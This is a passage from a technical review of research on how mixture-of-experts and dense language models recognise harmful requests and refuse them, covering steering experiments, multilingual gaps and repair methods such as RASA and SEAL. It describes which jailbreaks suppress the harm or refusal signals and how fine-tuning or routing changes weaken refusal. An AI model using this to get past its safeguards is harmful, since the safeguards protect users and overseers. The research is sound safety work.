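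The first result is good evidence, because a vector that merely promoted refusal words would not produce "Certainly". The second is weaker because "No" is a refusal word, so the refusal direction would make it more likely whether or not the model's assessment of harm had changed. Indeed, adding the refusal direction to a harmful request changed the correct "Certainly" to "No". The test shows that the two directions have different effects, but it can't show that the refusal direction leaves the assessment of harm unchanged.

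The similarity between the two directions also depends on depth. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) computed both directions at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B, using 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts. The directions were most similar around layer 12 of 32 and nearly at right angles in the late layers. This similarity could explain why steering in the middle layers can affect both recognition and refusal.

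Because recognising harm and refusing are separate, a jailbroken model can represent a request as harmful and still answer it. Zhao and colleagues built a detector from the harm signal in Qwen2 and tested it on persuasive prompts that had got past the model's refusals. It classified 75 per cent correctly, compared with 17.8 per cent for Llama Guard 3 8B, a model trained to detect unsafe content. Chua and colleagues found that whether the harm signal survives depends on the jailbreak. A role-play jailbreak suppressed the refusal signal and left the harm signal in place, while a method that rewrites the request suppressed the harm signal instead. With the rewriting method, the harm signal returned once the model was writing the harmful answer, too late to stop it.

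### Is the gap specific to MoE models?

Dense models show the same order. In the 18 pairs of base and chat models that Weng and colleagues compared, early attention blocks did most to make harm readable from the residual stream, and late feed-forward networks pushed hardest towards refusal words. Chat training did not make harm systematically easier to read, but it raised the last quarter of the layers' median share of the feed-forward networks' positive push towards refusal from 23 to 64 per cent. The early recognition of harm in gpt-oss-20b is therefore expected of language models in general and need not come from its safety training.

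The layers that write a refusal may not be the ones where training stored it. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) moved weights between models and found that transferable refusal depended mostly on feed-forward networks, especially those in layers 8 to 11. This is compatible with refusals being written in late layers, because middle layers could prepare a signal that late layers turn into words. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (Kompella and Mahajan, 2026) reports that refusals are also written late in Sarvam-30B, an MoE model.

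In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) studied seven dense models and the MoE model Qwen3-30B-A3B. They trained each further on harmless data, such as general instructions or maths problems, which can weaken refusal as a side effect. Before this training, they fitted probes for harm at the same two positions that Zhao and colleagues used. They then applied the probes unchanged to the retrained models, which tests whether the original signal survives. Fitting new probes would show only that some information about harm remained.

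Separation is the distance between the average probe scores of harmful and harmless requests, divided by the spread of the scores. Retention is the separation after training as a share of the separation before. The table compares the four Qwen3 models. Refusal counts as weakened if compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 percentage points.

| Model | Type | Retention at end of request | Retention at end of template, refusal kept | Retention at end of template, refusal weakened |
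|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Dense | 1.01–1.03 | 0.62–0.89 | 0.44–0.53 |
| Qwen3-14B | Dense | 0.97–1.01 | 0.51–0.85 | 0.35–0.49 |
| Qwen3-32B | Dense | 1.00–1.02 | 0.88–0.99 | 0.57–0.76 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | MoE | 1.00–1.04 | 0.78–0.91 | 0.41–0.50 |

The MoE model's results fall within the range of the dense models' results. In all four models, the harm signal at the end of the request survived even when refusal weakened, while the signal at the end of the template shrank. Some shrinkage there is normal, because the model computes the first word of its answer at that position, and any further training changes its answers. Cao and colleagues checked this with a probe for the length of the request. Across all the models, median retention of the length signal at the end of the template was 0.72 where refusal survived and 0.58 where it weakened. For the harm signal, it was 0.87 and 0.38,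 so the harm signal followed refusal much more closely. The two groups of retrained models began to diverge between 30 and 69 per cent of the way through the layers, depending on the model.

This is evidence that both kinds of model can recognise a request as harmful without refusing it. It doesn't compare how many layers separate recognition from refusal before any retraining, and one MoE model isn't enough to generalise to all of them. The comparison also shows only a limited amount about experts, because the training changed only the attention weights of Qwen3-30B-A3B. The router and the experts kept their original weights, yet compliance with harmful requests rose from 0.7 per cent to between 11 and 22 per cent in the 9 of 15 training runs that weakened refusal. Refusal in an MoE model can therefore weaken without any change to the experts' weights, if attention changes the experts' inputs.

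## Why a change at one layer can fail, and when it works

If a model can represent a request as harmful and still answer it, strengthening the harm signal should restore some of the missing refusals. Kompella and Mahajan tested this in Sarvam-30B, an MoE model for English and the major Indian languages. They first added the harm direction at layer 10 during one forward pass, the run through all the layers that produces a single token, but the effect disappeared before the output. When they added it at the same layer for every generated token, the model refused 65 per cent of the harmful requests it had previously answered. Changing one layer can therefore work, but apparently not if the change is made in only one pass.

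### Harm signals in six languages

Sarvam-30B has 30 billion parameters and writes out its reasoning before it answers. It has 19 layers, numbered 0 to 18. Layer 0 is dense, and each of the others has 128 experts, of which the router picks six per token. Sarvam-30B also has a shared expert, unlike the four models in most of the research on refusal.

Multilingual models often refuse a harmful request in English but answer it in a language with less training data. To study this gap, Kompella and Mahajan used 100 harmful prompts, each paired with a similar harmless one, in English, Hindi, Bengali, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam. The pairing removes much of the difference in topic between harmful and harmless prompts. A language model and a set of text patterns labelled the responses as refusals or compliance, and the two agreed on 38 of 39 responses in a sample.

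For each language, they computed a harm direction as the difference in means between harmful and harmless prompts. At layer 11, the harm directions of the Indian languages had an average cosine similarity of 0.95 with one another and 0.90 with the English direction. The middle layers also carried the least information about language. A classifier identified a prompt's language with 99.6 per cent accuracy at layer 1, 40 per cent at layer 11 and 96 per cent at layer 18. Guessing would give 17 per cent.

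Kompella and Mahajan conclude that the model detects harm in the Indian languages. But similar directions can differ in strength. The English harm direction had a length of 37.4, compared with 22 to 25 for the others, and probes for harm were about 7 percentage points more accurate in English. An earlier paper, *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025), found that languages share a refusal direction. It attributes the gap between languages partly to models separating harmful from harmless prompts poorly in many of them. Both accounts could be right if the harm signal is present in every language but too weak in some to trigger a refusal.

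### The change that writes the refusal

Kompella and Mahajan separately computed a refusal direction by comparing the residual stream when the model refused with the stream when it complied. The length of this difference grew from 2.2 at layer 4 to 13.7 at layer 11 and 81.7 at layer 18. The residual stream is unusually large at layer 18, which probably accounts for some of the final increase.

The refusal direction was nearly at right angles to the harm direction, with an overall cosine similarity of at most 0.10 at every layer. At layer 11, the similarity in individual languages ranged from 0.04 in English to 0.15 in Tamil. Part of the angle may come from the method, because the harm direction is taken from tokens in the prompt and the refusal direction from the point where the model gives its verdict. The two signals are not independent, since adding the harm direction can cause a refusal.

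English and the Indian languages also shared fewer harm-linked experts at layer 18 than at layer 11. For each language and layer, the team listed the ten experts whose use correlated most strongly with harmful prompts. They compared lists with the Jaccard index, the number of experts on both lists divided by the number on either. The average score between English and the Indian languages was 0.43 at layer 11, the same as for two lists with six experts in common (6/14). At layer 18 it was 0.03, close to the 0.04 expected for random lists.

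Kompella and Mahajan suggest that refusal can fail in just one language because the last layers use different experts for each language. However, each language's list contains ten experts, no matter how weakly they correlate with harm. If hardly any experts in layer 18 correlate with harm, the lists would be mostly noise and would not overlap, whatever the language. A similar comparison by category of harm gave an overlap of 0.12 at layer 18, so the method can detect some agreement there, but that doesn't settle which explanation is right.

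### Adding the harm direction once

The table shows the effect of adding the harm direction at layer 10 in one pass. The team used early readout to measure the log probability of a refusal token at each layer, in nats. A rise of 1 nat multiplies the probability by about 2.7.

| Layer | Unmodified | Harm direction added at layer 10 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −6.05 | −4.35 | +1.70 |
| 12 | −10.60 | −8.98 | +1.62 |
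| 14 | −17.51 | −16.89 | +0.62 |
| 18 (output) | −38.39 | −39.70 | −1.31 |

At layer 10, adding the direction made the refusal token about 5.5 times as likely. The effect was almost intact at layer 12 but had largely faded by layer 14, and at the output the refusal token was less likely than before. Adding the direction at layer 15 instead had no effect. Adding it at several layers extended the rise by only one or two layers, and the rise never reached layers 15 to 18.

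These figures don't show that the final answer would have stayed the same. In the unmodified model, the refusal token has a probability of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ at the output, so it would have remained far too unlikely to be chosen even if the whole rise had persisted to the output. Sarvam-30B also reasons before answering, so a refusal word is an unlikely next token at most points, even in a response that ends in refusal. The paper doesn't specify the token position of this measurement.

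### Adding it at every token

In the second experiment, Kompella and Mahajan added the harm direction at layer 10 to the newest token's vector at every step of generation. This restored 65 per cent of refusals (95 per cent interval 50 to 78) and made the model refuse 4 per cent of harmless prompts (1 to 13). Judging by the intervals, the two rates probably come from only about 40 and 50 prompts respectively. A random direction of the same length restored about 13 per cent of refusals, so most of the effect depended on the direction itself.

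Repeating the change across passes can help because each pass affects the next. The model adds every token it generates to its input, so one changed word can alter the rest of the reasoning. Later tokens can also attend to the changed vectors of earlier ones.

Suppose the model refuses if any of the 20 sentences in its reasoning mentions that the request is harmful. If each sentence has a 2 per cent chance of doing so, the model refuses 1 − 0.98²⁰ = 33 per cent of the time. Raising the chance to 10 per cent for one sentence increases the refusal rate to only 39 per cent, while raising it for all 20 increases the rate to 88 per cent.

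The two experiments in Sarvam-30B differ in what they measure as well as in the number of passes. The first measures the probability of one token, while the second measures whether the finished response is a refusal. The paper does not report a cleaner comparison, which would be to add the direction once, let the model finish its response and count the refusals.

Better evidence comes from a dense reasoning model. In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) took 100 harmful requests that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B normally refused and steered the model away from refusing them. They varied what happened to its written reasoning.

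| Reasoning | Steering during the answer | Compliance rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original text, kept fixed | Yes | 39% |
| None | Yes | 70% |
| Newly written under steering | Yes | 94% |
| Text written under steering, then reused | No | 48% |

Steering often failed when the original reasoning was kept, even though the team applied it at every token position. Steering worked much better when the model could rewrite its reasoning, and the rewritten text had a large effect even without steering, so the decision depends partly on the text. This model is dense, so the problem with changing a single pass seems to come from generating text step by step rather than from sparse routing.

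### Changing the late layers

If late layers write the refusal, one might try to change them directly. Kompella and Mahajan used two methods to find the blocks responsible. The first passes each block's output through the model's final matrix to measure how much it adds to the refusal token's score. The second multiplies activations by gradients to approximate each block's total effect, including its effect through later layers.

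By the second method, the experts in layer 18 contributed +9.5 and the attention block in the same layer contributed −8.9, while all other layers were near zero. The attention block therefore seemed to oppose the experts' contribution to refusal. The first method gave the same signs for both blocks. But large terms that cancel are common near a model's output, as the team notes for the first method, so attribution alone is weak evidence that either block controls refusal.

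The team then changed these components and measured the effect on the model's perplexity, which is the exponential of its average loss on ordinary text. Higher perplexity means worse prediction.

| Change in Sarvam-30B | Restored refusals | Perplexity relative to the unmodified model |
|---|---|---|
| Halving the attention output in layer 18 | 54% | 1.09 |
| Reducing it to a quarter | 37% | 1.92 |
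| Doubling the whole expert block's output in layer 18 | 50%, with degraded text | 2.16 |
| Tripling the shared expert's output in layer 18 | 0% | 23.7 |
| Editing a few selected attention heads | 3% | 1.01 |
| Removing a few selected attention heads | 0% | 0.94 |

Halving the attention output at layer 18 did little damage and caused only 1 of 35 harmless prompts to be refused. Reducing it further restored fewer refusals and did more damage. The paper doesn't report results for halving the attention output at any other layer, so we can't tell how specific the effect is to layer 18.

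Amplifying the experts had harmful side effects, probably because it amplifies their whole output, not just the part related to refusal. The 50 per cent figure is based on only six prompts. Tripling the shared expert's output ruined the text and did not restore any refusals.

Editing individual attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention block, had no measurable effect, since the unmodified model already refused 3 per cent of these prompts when tested again. Most of the edited models' responses also hit the length limit before reaching an answer. Even a better test might find little effect if many heads contribute to refusal. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) found that in the dense model OLMo-3-7B, the most important head accounted for 11.7 per cent of the attention heads' measured contribution to refusal, and that it took 67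 heads to reach 80 per cent.

It is unclear whether halving late attention is better than adding the harm direction at layer 10. The 54 and 65 per cent figures come from different sets of prompts, and Kompella and Mahajan did not measure perplexity for the layer 10 intervention.

### What replicated in Qwen3-30B-A3B

The team repeated part of the study in a version of Qwen3-30B-A3B that does not reason before answering. This model also complied with harmful prompts more often in the Indian languages, at an average of 28 per cent, than in English, at 7 per cent. The overlap between languages' harm-related experts again peaked in the middle layers and fell to chance by the end of the network.

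The pattern of opposing blocks recurred, with gradient attributions of +10.2 for the experts in the last layer and −10.2 for an attention block seven layers earlier. Reducing the opposing attention left perplexity unchanged, but the paper doesn't report how many refusals this restored.

In Qwen3-30B-A3B, amplifying the experts across a band of layers raised refusals by 24 percentage points to 59 per cent and increased perplexity to 1.20 times its original value. Further amplification did not increase refusals and eventually made the text incoherent. Kompella and Mahajan attribute the weaker control to the model's lack of a shared expert. They argue that amplifying the shared expert in Sarvam-30B changes that model's behaviour with little damage, but their own results from tripling the expert's output suggest otherwise. A smaller increase might work better.

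According to the paper, the near-right angle between the harm and refusal directions and the ease of controlling refusal through attention are both specific to each model. The difference between one pass and many remains untested in Qwen3-30B-A3B because the experiments did not use its reasoning version.

### Why steering one layer works in other studies

The successful steering experiments in gpt-oss-20b, Mixtral and OLMoE are consistent with the Sarvam-30B results. Marbut and colleagues changed one layer, but for every token of the prompt and the response. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) likewise studies refusal by adding the vector at each generated token. These methods are limited to particular layers, but they act throughout the response.

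Results for gpt-oss-20b still conflict. Marbut and colleagues found that whole-layer steering worked well when they made the model skip its reasoning. Yamaguchi and colleagues let the model reason and found that erasing one direction raised compliance, though less reliably than in models that don't reason. Reblitz-Richardson tested a varied set of new requests and found that no single direction removed refusal while keeping the text coherent. A direction taken from the end of the prompt removed 4 per cent of refusals. One averaged over the reasoning removed 88 per cent, but only by making the text incoherent.

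Reasoning probably explains some of the disagreement, especially since OpenAI trained gpt-oss-20b to consider safety policies before it answers. But the three studies used different directions, prompts and definitions of success, so none of them isolates the effect of reasoning in this model.

Single-direction changes also work poorly in some dense models. Reblitz-Richardson removed a refusal direction from one layer's weights and measured refusals on one set of harmful requests. Refusals fell from 57.5 per cent to zero in OLMo-3-7B and from 100 per cent to zero in Qwen2.5-7B, but only from 90 to 47.5 per cent in Llama-3.1-8B. A failure in an MoE model therefore does not by itself show that its experts are the cause.

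### When to expect failure

There are at least six reasons why a local change might fail to control refusal, and the evidence for them varies.

| Reason | Evidence in MoE models | Evidence in dense models |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong depth | Measured | Measured |
| Change limited to one pass | Partly measured | Measured |
| Context that supports refusal or compliance | Measured for reasoning, argued for system prompts | Measured for reasoning |
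| Compensation by later layers | Argued | Measured on other tasks |
| Changed routing in later layers | Measured in Mixtral, with conflicting results | Does not apply |
| Experts that run too rarely to measure | Argued | Does not apply |

The layer's depth is the explanation with the most direct support. Kompella and Mahajan added the harm direction at every token and restored 87 per cent of refusals at layer 5, 93 per cent at layer 8 and 80 per cent at layer 10, but only 47 per cent at layer 12 and 29 per cent at layer 14. The figure for layer 10 was 65 per cent in their main experiment, which shows how much these estimates vary. An early change gives the remaining layers more chances to turn a harm signal into a refusal. COAI Research also reported that the middle layers of gpt-oss-20b were the easiest to steer.

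*Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) found that, in Qwen3-8B and other dense models, steering worked better in layers that detect harm than in layers that carry out the refusal. Strong steering towards refusal sharply lowered Qwen3-8B's score on a general knowledge test, so choosing a good layer does not remove this side effect.

The depth at which a change affects refusal differs between models. Reblitz-Richardson replaced activations from harmful requests with activations from matched requests, and measured the change in the refusal signal. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing harmful content this way weakened the signal at layers 8, 12 and 14, but had no clear effect at layer 16. In OLMo-3-7B, which also has 32 layers, the same kind of change worked at layer 16. A change that works at one layer in one model can therefore fail in another model, even at the same fraction of total depth.

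A change can fail even when it is repeated at every token. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) steered models off topic and found that they sometimes restarted their answer and returned to the question while the steering was still active. Llama-3.3-70B did this explicitly in 3.8 per cent of cases. The study shows that later text can undo the effect of constant steering, although it was not about refusal.

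### Refusal that depends on context

A change at one layer may be too weak if the context keeps supplying reasons to refuse. For example, in the dense model that Yang and colleagues studied, steering had less effect with the original reasoning than with no reasoning.

Written reasoning also strongly affects refusal in gpt-oss-20b. When Reblitz-Richardson inserted reasoning that presented harmless requests as harmful, the model refused all seven tested. Reasoning that defended harmful requests changed 6 of 10 refusals into compliance, and 5 of 10 when repeated. The samples are tiny, but the effect in both directions suggests that the decision to refuse is not fixed by the end of the prompt.

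The explanation is less certain for system prompts. Marbut and colleagues found that safety instructions weakened expert-level steering, but their experiments can't show whether attention was responsible.

### Compensation by later layers

Later layers may also cancel a change. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that when researchers disabled one attention layer, another could compensate for it. It also found late feed-forward layers that lowered the score of whichever token was currently most likely. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) also found compensation, but it was noisy. Part of it came from normalisation, which rescales the stream after a component is removed, even if no other component responds.

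Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, offer a more precise account. They asked four dense chat models whether statements were true or false, using pairs of statements that differed in one fact. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for 53 to 57 per cent of the effect on the answer. The team gradually changed the signal in these neurons and measured how much other components then contributed. Most followed a straight line:

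$$E_r(\lambda) = \mathrm{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

Here $E_r$ is the support that component $r$ gives to the correct answer, and $\lambda$ is the strength of the signal in the main neurons. $\lambda$ is 1 in the unmodified model, 0 when the signal is absent and −1 when it is reversed. The constant $\mathrm{own}_r$ is the part of the support that does not depend on this signal. If $\gamma_r$ is negative, the component is a counterweight, which opposes the signal more as the signal grows.

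A counterweight with $\mathrm{own}_r = 1$ and $\gamma_r = -2$ contributes 1 − 2 = −1 in the unmodified model, so it opposes the correct answer. If a researcher removes the main signal, the counterweight contributes +1. The same fixed relationship produces both values, even though the component appears to have switched on to repair the damage.

Of 81 components that the main neurons could influence, 68 had a reliable slope, 52 of which were counterweights. The team could partly predict the size of the slope from the weights alone. But they had selected components linked to words for truth and falsehood, so these numbers don't show how common counterweights are in a whole model.

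The opposing attention in Sarvam-30B could help explain why adding the harm direction once had no lasting effect, if it subtracts more when the refusal signal is stronger. Testing this would require adding the direction at layer 10 and measuring whether the opposition at layer 18 increases. Kompella and Mahajan do not report this measurement. Ahmad and colleagues did not study refusal or MoE models, and they weakened and reversed a signal but did not strengthen it beyond its normal level.

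The signal could also fade even if nothing counteracts it. Suppose an added vector is a quarter as long as the residual stream at layer 10. If the stream grows to six times that length by layer 18 and the added vector stays the same, the vector is only about 4 per cent as long as the stream when the final normalisation rescales the stream. This could explain a loss of influence, but not why the refusal token became less likely than before.

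### Changed routing and rarely used experts

Two further problems are specific to MoE models. First, steering one layer can change which experts run in later layers. In *RARE*, Zhang and colleagues tested four steering methods on Mixtral and found an average success rate of 9.5 per cent. When they kept the expert choices from the unmodified model, the rate rose to 51.8 per cent. Changed routing therefore caused much of the failure in their experiment.

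Changed routing does not always stop steering from working. Whole-layer steering worked well in Mixtral even though Marbut and colleagues did not hold the routing fixed. The two studies used different steering methods, so the effect of changed routing may depend on the direction and strength of the steering vector.

*What MoE Routing Controls* (2026) changed only the routing, leaving each expert's input the same at the point of intervention. Forcing tokens through experts linked to a format changed the model's text. Forcing them through experts linked to a concept raised the next-token probabilities of words for that concept but left the text largely unchanged. The study did not test refusal, so we don't know which case refusal would resemble.

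The average output of an expert that rarely runs is hard to estimate. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, the router picks 8 of 128 experts for each token, so an average expert runs on 1 token in 16. With 200 harmful prompts and one token position per prompt, an average expert produces about 12 outputs. An expert that runs on 1 per cent of tokens produces about 2, and the random error in its average output is ten times as large as it would be if the expert ran on all 200 prompts.

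Marbut and colleagues forced every expert to run on every token. This provides enough data but doesn't show what a rarely used expert does in ordinary use. If an intervention on such an expert fails, the expert may have no role in refusal, its estimated direction may be poor, or it may hardly ever run. No experiment has separated these possibilities for refusal.

### Changing weights instead of activations

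Adding a vector to the residual stream changes the input to every later component, however many experts a model has. Changing an expert's weights affects only the tokens the router sends to it. A dense model with 48 layers runs all 48 of its feed-forward networks on every token. Qwen3-30B-A3B also has 48 layers, but it runs only 384 of its 6,144 experts on a given token.

Changing one layer's feed-forward computation for every possible token requires editing one network in the dense model and possibly all 128 experts in the MoE model. Editing a few experts could still be enough if they run on the tokens that matter for refusal. But if English and Hindi requests use different experts in the last layer, as Kompella and Mahajan suggest for Sarvam-30B, an edit that works in English may have little effect in Hindi. The number of experts is a reason to expect one-layer edits to fail, but it doesn't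 show how often they do.

The number can be even larger in newer models. *Routes of Reasoning* (2026) lists Qwen3.6-35B-A3B as having 256 routed experts in each of 40 layers, or 10,240 in total, along with shared experts. Attention and shared experts avoid the coverage problem because they run on every token. But they also affect much more than refusal, as the damage from amplifying Sarvam-30B's shared expert shows.

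Results from changing activations do not always hold for changing weights, even in a dense model. When Reblitz-Richardson removed OLMo-3-7B's refusal direction from the activations at one layer, 33 of 100 responses changed from compliance to refusal and 17 changed the other way. Removing it from the weights had eliminated refusals on the requests tested. The weight change stops one layer from writing along the direction, while the activation change also removes what earlier layers have written.

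### The missing comparison with dense models

None of these experiments shows that sparse routing makes refusal harder to change at one layer. To test this, researchers would need a dense model and an MoE model with the same training data and safety training, and similar size or computation per token. They would then apply the same intervention to both and count coherent refusals and answers.

The closest architectural comparisons do not test refusal. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) matched dense and MoE models by active parameters where possible, but trained probes for concepts. *Mixture of Wide Experts* (2026) trained its own dense and MoE models, which gives more control over the comparison, but the largest has only 364 million parameters, and the models in its controlled task do not use exactly the same amount of computation. Comparisons of jailbreaks and retraining within the Qwen3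 family do concern refusal, but the dense and MoE models differ in more than their routing.

There is also little evidence from very large models. Marbut and colleagues cite work by Dahlke and colleagues that changed the behaviour of DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, by controlling its experts. That work tested routing, so it doesn't show whether changing one layer's residual stream would work. The largest MoE model studied here for residual-stream steering is gpt-oss-120b, where *A Case Study of How Intuition and Reasoning Interact in Language Models* found the refusal direction unreliable. Marbut and colleagues expect their results to extend to full-size MoE models because steering results have extended to full-size dense models, but they lacked the computing resources to test this.

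## Repairing and preserving refusal in sparse models

A developer who wants an MoE model to refuse harmful requests more reliably has to choose which weights to train: the router, some of the routed experts, the shared experts, attention, or all of them. Several papers from 2025 and 2026 weakened refusal by changing the routing or a few experts, so a good repair should also withstand such changes. It should do so without much loss of ability or refusal of harmless requests (over-refusal).

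Training the whole model, including the router, is the simplest option, but it can leave unsafe experts unchanged. Suppose one expert produces harmful answers to jailbreak prompts and another produces refusals. Training can change the first expert, or it can teach the router to pick the second one instead. If only the router changes, the first expert is as unsafe as before, and a new jailbreak that makes the router pick it will work.

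### Choosing experts to retrain

*SAFEX* lightly retrains its "control" experts, which takes little compute because there are so few of them. By definition, the router picks these experts less often on jailbreak prompts, so retraining them should help most with plain harmful requests, which the models mostly refused already.

RASA, the method in *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models*, selects nearly the opposite experts, although both papers call their selection "safety-critical". It starts from pairs of prompts, each with a harmful request that the model refuses and a jailbreak version that the model answers. It then scores expert $e$ in layer $l$ by how much more often the router picks it on the jailbreak versions:

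$$\Delta_{l,e} = P(\text{active} \mid \text{jailbreak}) - P(\text{active} \mid \text{refused request})$$

RASA trains the highest-scoring experts to refuse the jailbreak prompts while the router and all other experts stay frozen. It then freezes the experts and trains the router so that average routing on jailbreak prompts moves towards routing on the refused versions of those prompts. The team repeated both steps for three rounds. Freezing the router only partly blocks the shortcut, because retraining an expert changes the residual stream, which later routers take as input.

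The table shows the results of training on three kinds of jailbreak together: scrambled text, nested fiction and persuasion. Over-refusal is the share of harmless but alarming-sounding requests that the model refused. MMLU tests general knowledge and GSM8K tests maths.

| Model | Harmless responses to the three jailbreaks | Over-refusal | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE, original | 47%, 10%, 24% | 17% | 38% | 62% |
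| OLMoE, RASA | 100%, 100%, 98% | 24% | 42% | 71% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, original | 4%, 4%, 9% | 5% | 74% | 94% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, RASA | 100%, 100%, 100% | 24% | 81% | 92% |

RASA greatly improves resistance to jailbreaks. Its main drawback is over-refusal, which rose almost fivefold in Qwen3-30B-A3B. RASA trains on no general material, so the higher MMLU scores are probably noise or a change in answering style. A loss of a few points would be equally hard to interpret.

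The repair works best on the kinds of jailbreak used in training. After training on persuasion alone, Qwen3-30B-A3B responded harmlessly to every persuasion prompt, but to only 6 per cent of the nested prompts and none of the scrambled ones. With a version of RASA made for conversations, OLMoE responded harmlessly only 45 to 55 per cent of the time to an automated attacker that adapts over several turns.

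### Did the training repair experts or reroute prompts?

To test for the shortcut, the RASA team trained OLMoE with RASA and, separately, with ordinary training of all weights. They then made each trained model use the original model's expert choices while processing the prompt. If the training had only rerouted jailbreak prompts, its benefit should disappear.

| Jailbreak | Original model | All weights trained | Same, with original routing | RASA | Same, with original routing |
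|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scrambled text | 47% | 99% | 61% | 100% | 94% |
| Nested fiction | 10% | 100% | 54% | 100% | 96% |
| Persuasion | 24% | 100% | 55% | 100% | 96% |

Ordinary training retained 27 to 49 per cent of its improvement over the original model, compared with 89 to 96 per cent for RASA. Ordinary training therefore seems to have worked partly by changing some experts and partly by sending prompts to different ones.

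The comparison makes RASA look somewhat better than it should, because ordinary training had badly damaged OLMoE. Depending on the jailbreak used in training, the model refused 72 to 100 per cent of the harmless requests, and its GSM8K score fell to between 1 and 37 per cent. The new expert weights had also never run with the old routing, so some of the drop may come from the mismatch. RASA had barely changed the routing, so there was little to restore.

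It is less clear that RASA finds the right experts. When the team moved only the retrained experts into the original model, harmless responses rose from 10 to 74 per cent, so changes to these experts are enough for most of the repair. Restoring their original weights in the RASA model lowered harmless responses from 100 to 31 per cent, while restoring those of the same number of random experts lowered them only to 92 per cent. But RASA had left most of those random experts unchanged, so restoring their weights could have had little effect, whatever their role.

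The team also ran a fairer control, in which they trained random experts from the start. In OLMoE, these experts learned to refuse the jailbreak used in training as well as the selected experts did. After training on scrambled text, they gave far more harmless responses to the other two kinds of jailbreak, at 96 and 84 per cent compared with 18 and 20 per cent for the selected experts. But they also over-refused more, at 34 per cent compared with 12, and this rate reached 84 and 93 per cent after training on the other jailbreaks. Many experts can evidently learn to refuse, and the benefit of RASA's selection is that it limits the side effects.

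RASA's selection of experts is also less precise than it sounds. It is supposed to retrain 10 to 15 per cent of the experts in each layer, but in OLMoE it selected 234 to 265 different experts during training, and 86 to 96 per cent of them were in the first four layers. Those layers have only 256 experts in total, so RASA selected at least 200 of the 256, which is closer to retraining the first four layers than to repairing a few unsafe experts.

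### Training the parts that always run

*SEAL* (Meng, Hindriks and colleagues, 2026) adds small trainable matrices to the shared experts only, so that the repair reaches every token. All the original weights stay frozen, and the added matrices amount to at most 0.25 per cent of the model's parameters.

The training data are 41,251 prompts, each with a safer response $y_s$ and a less safe one $y_u$. The method, direct preference optimisation, minimises

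$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_s \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_s \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_u \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_u \mid x)}\right]\right)$$

averaged over the prompts $x$. Here $\pi$ is the probability that the model in training gives to a response, $\pi_0$ is the original model's probability, $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\beta$ sets how strongly the loss reacts to a difference. The loss falls when the safer response gains probability relative to the less safe one.

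The table gives compliance rates before and after training, on direct harmful requests and on jailbreaks. Ability is the average score on five ordinary tests.

| Model | Direct requests | Jailbreaks | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B | 27.5% → 15.6% | 66.4% → 57.5% | 49.9 → 49.5 |
| DeepSeekMoE-16B | 61.3% → 8.5% | 70.1% → 46.8% | 43.9 → 43.4 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 20.7% → 2.4% | 53.6% → 33.8% | 61.5 → 60.8 |
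| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 5.8% → 1.1% | 31.9% → 24.0% | 69.6 → 69.2 |

The models lose little ability, but two of them also improve only slightly on jailbreaks. Meng and colleagues did not measure over-refusal, which is a serious gap because training on so many safety examples could make a model more cautious about everything. The results for random experts in the RASA study show how much of an apparent safety gain can come from this added caution.

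Meng and colleagues compared shared with routed experts in Qwen1.5-MoE by applying the same training to both. Three routed experts have about as many trainable weights as the shared one. The shared-expert results come from a variant of the method that also discourages changes to neurons that already respond to harmful text.

| Experts trained | Compliance, direct requests | Compliance, jailbreaks |
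|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5% | 66.4% |
| 3 routed | 22.2% | 66.0% |
| 10 routed | 18.8% | 63.7% |
| Shared | 13.1% | 56.5% |
| Shared and 3 routed | 8.2% | 61.8% |

Training the shared expert worked better than training ten routed experts, which together had several times as many trainable weights. The router in this model picks 4 of 60 routed experts for each token, so an average routed expert learns from one token in 15, while the shared expert learns from every token. This difference could explain the result even if refusal was not originally located in the shared expert. It also gives developers a practical reason to train the shared expert.

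The abstract of *SEAL* gives a compliance rate of 4.8 per cent for the method combined with a router-level defence. In the results, however, that figure comes from training the shared expert and three routed experts together, then testing the model with some neurons disabled. Meng and colleagues leave combinations with router defences to future work.

The method is weakest in Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, whose shared expert is about a tenth as wide as the one in Qwen1.5-MoE. When the team disabled neurons linked to harm in the routed experts, the trained model complied with 13.2 per cent of direct requests, compared with 5.9 per cent for the original. A small shared expert evidently can't replace what the routed experts do. The method can't be applied to models without shared experts, such as Mixtral and gpt-oss-20b.

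Attention also runs on every token, and every MoE model has it. Neither RASA nor *SEAL* tests training attention alone, so there is no direct comparison with the other choices. Cao and colleagues weakened refusal in Qwen3-30B-A3B by training only its attention weights on harmless data, which suggests that training attention on refusals could strengthen refusal. Crude changes to attention can make a model worse at predicting text, as the higher perplexity in Sarvam-30B showed.

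### Keeping refusal through later training

Users often train a model further for their own tasks, and a small amount of harmful data can undo its refusals. After Meng and colleagues trained their models on 300 harmful examples, even the protected versions complied with 47 to 87 per cent of harmful requests.

SafeMoE, a method from Kim, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Defending MoE LLMs against Harmful Fine-Tuning via Safety Routing Alignment*, is meant for this situation. It assumes that a model refuses because its router sends harmful requests to particular experts, and that later training breaks this routing. Before the training starts, SafeMoE records the original routing weights at the last token of 100 harmful instructions. Once per pass through the training data, it adds some steps that minimise

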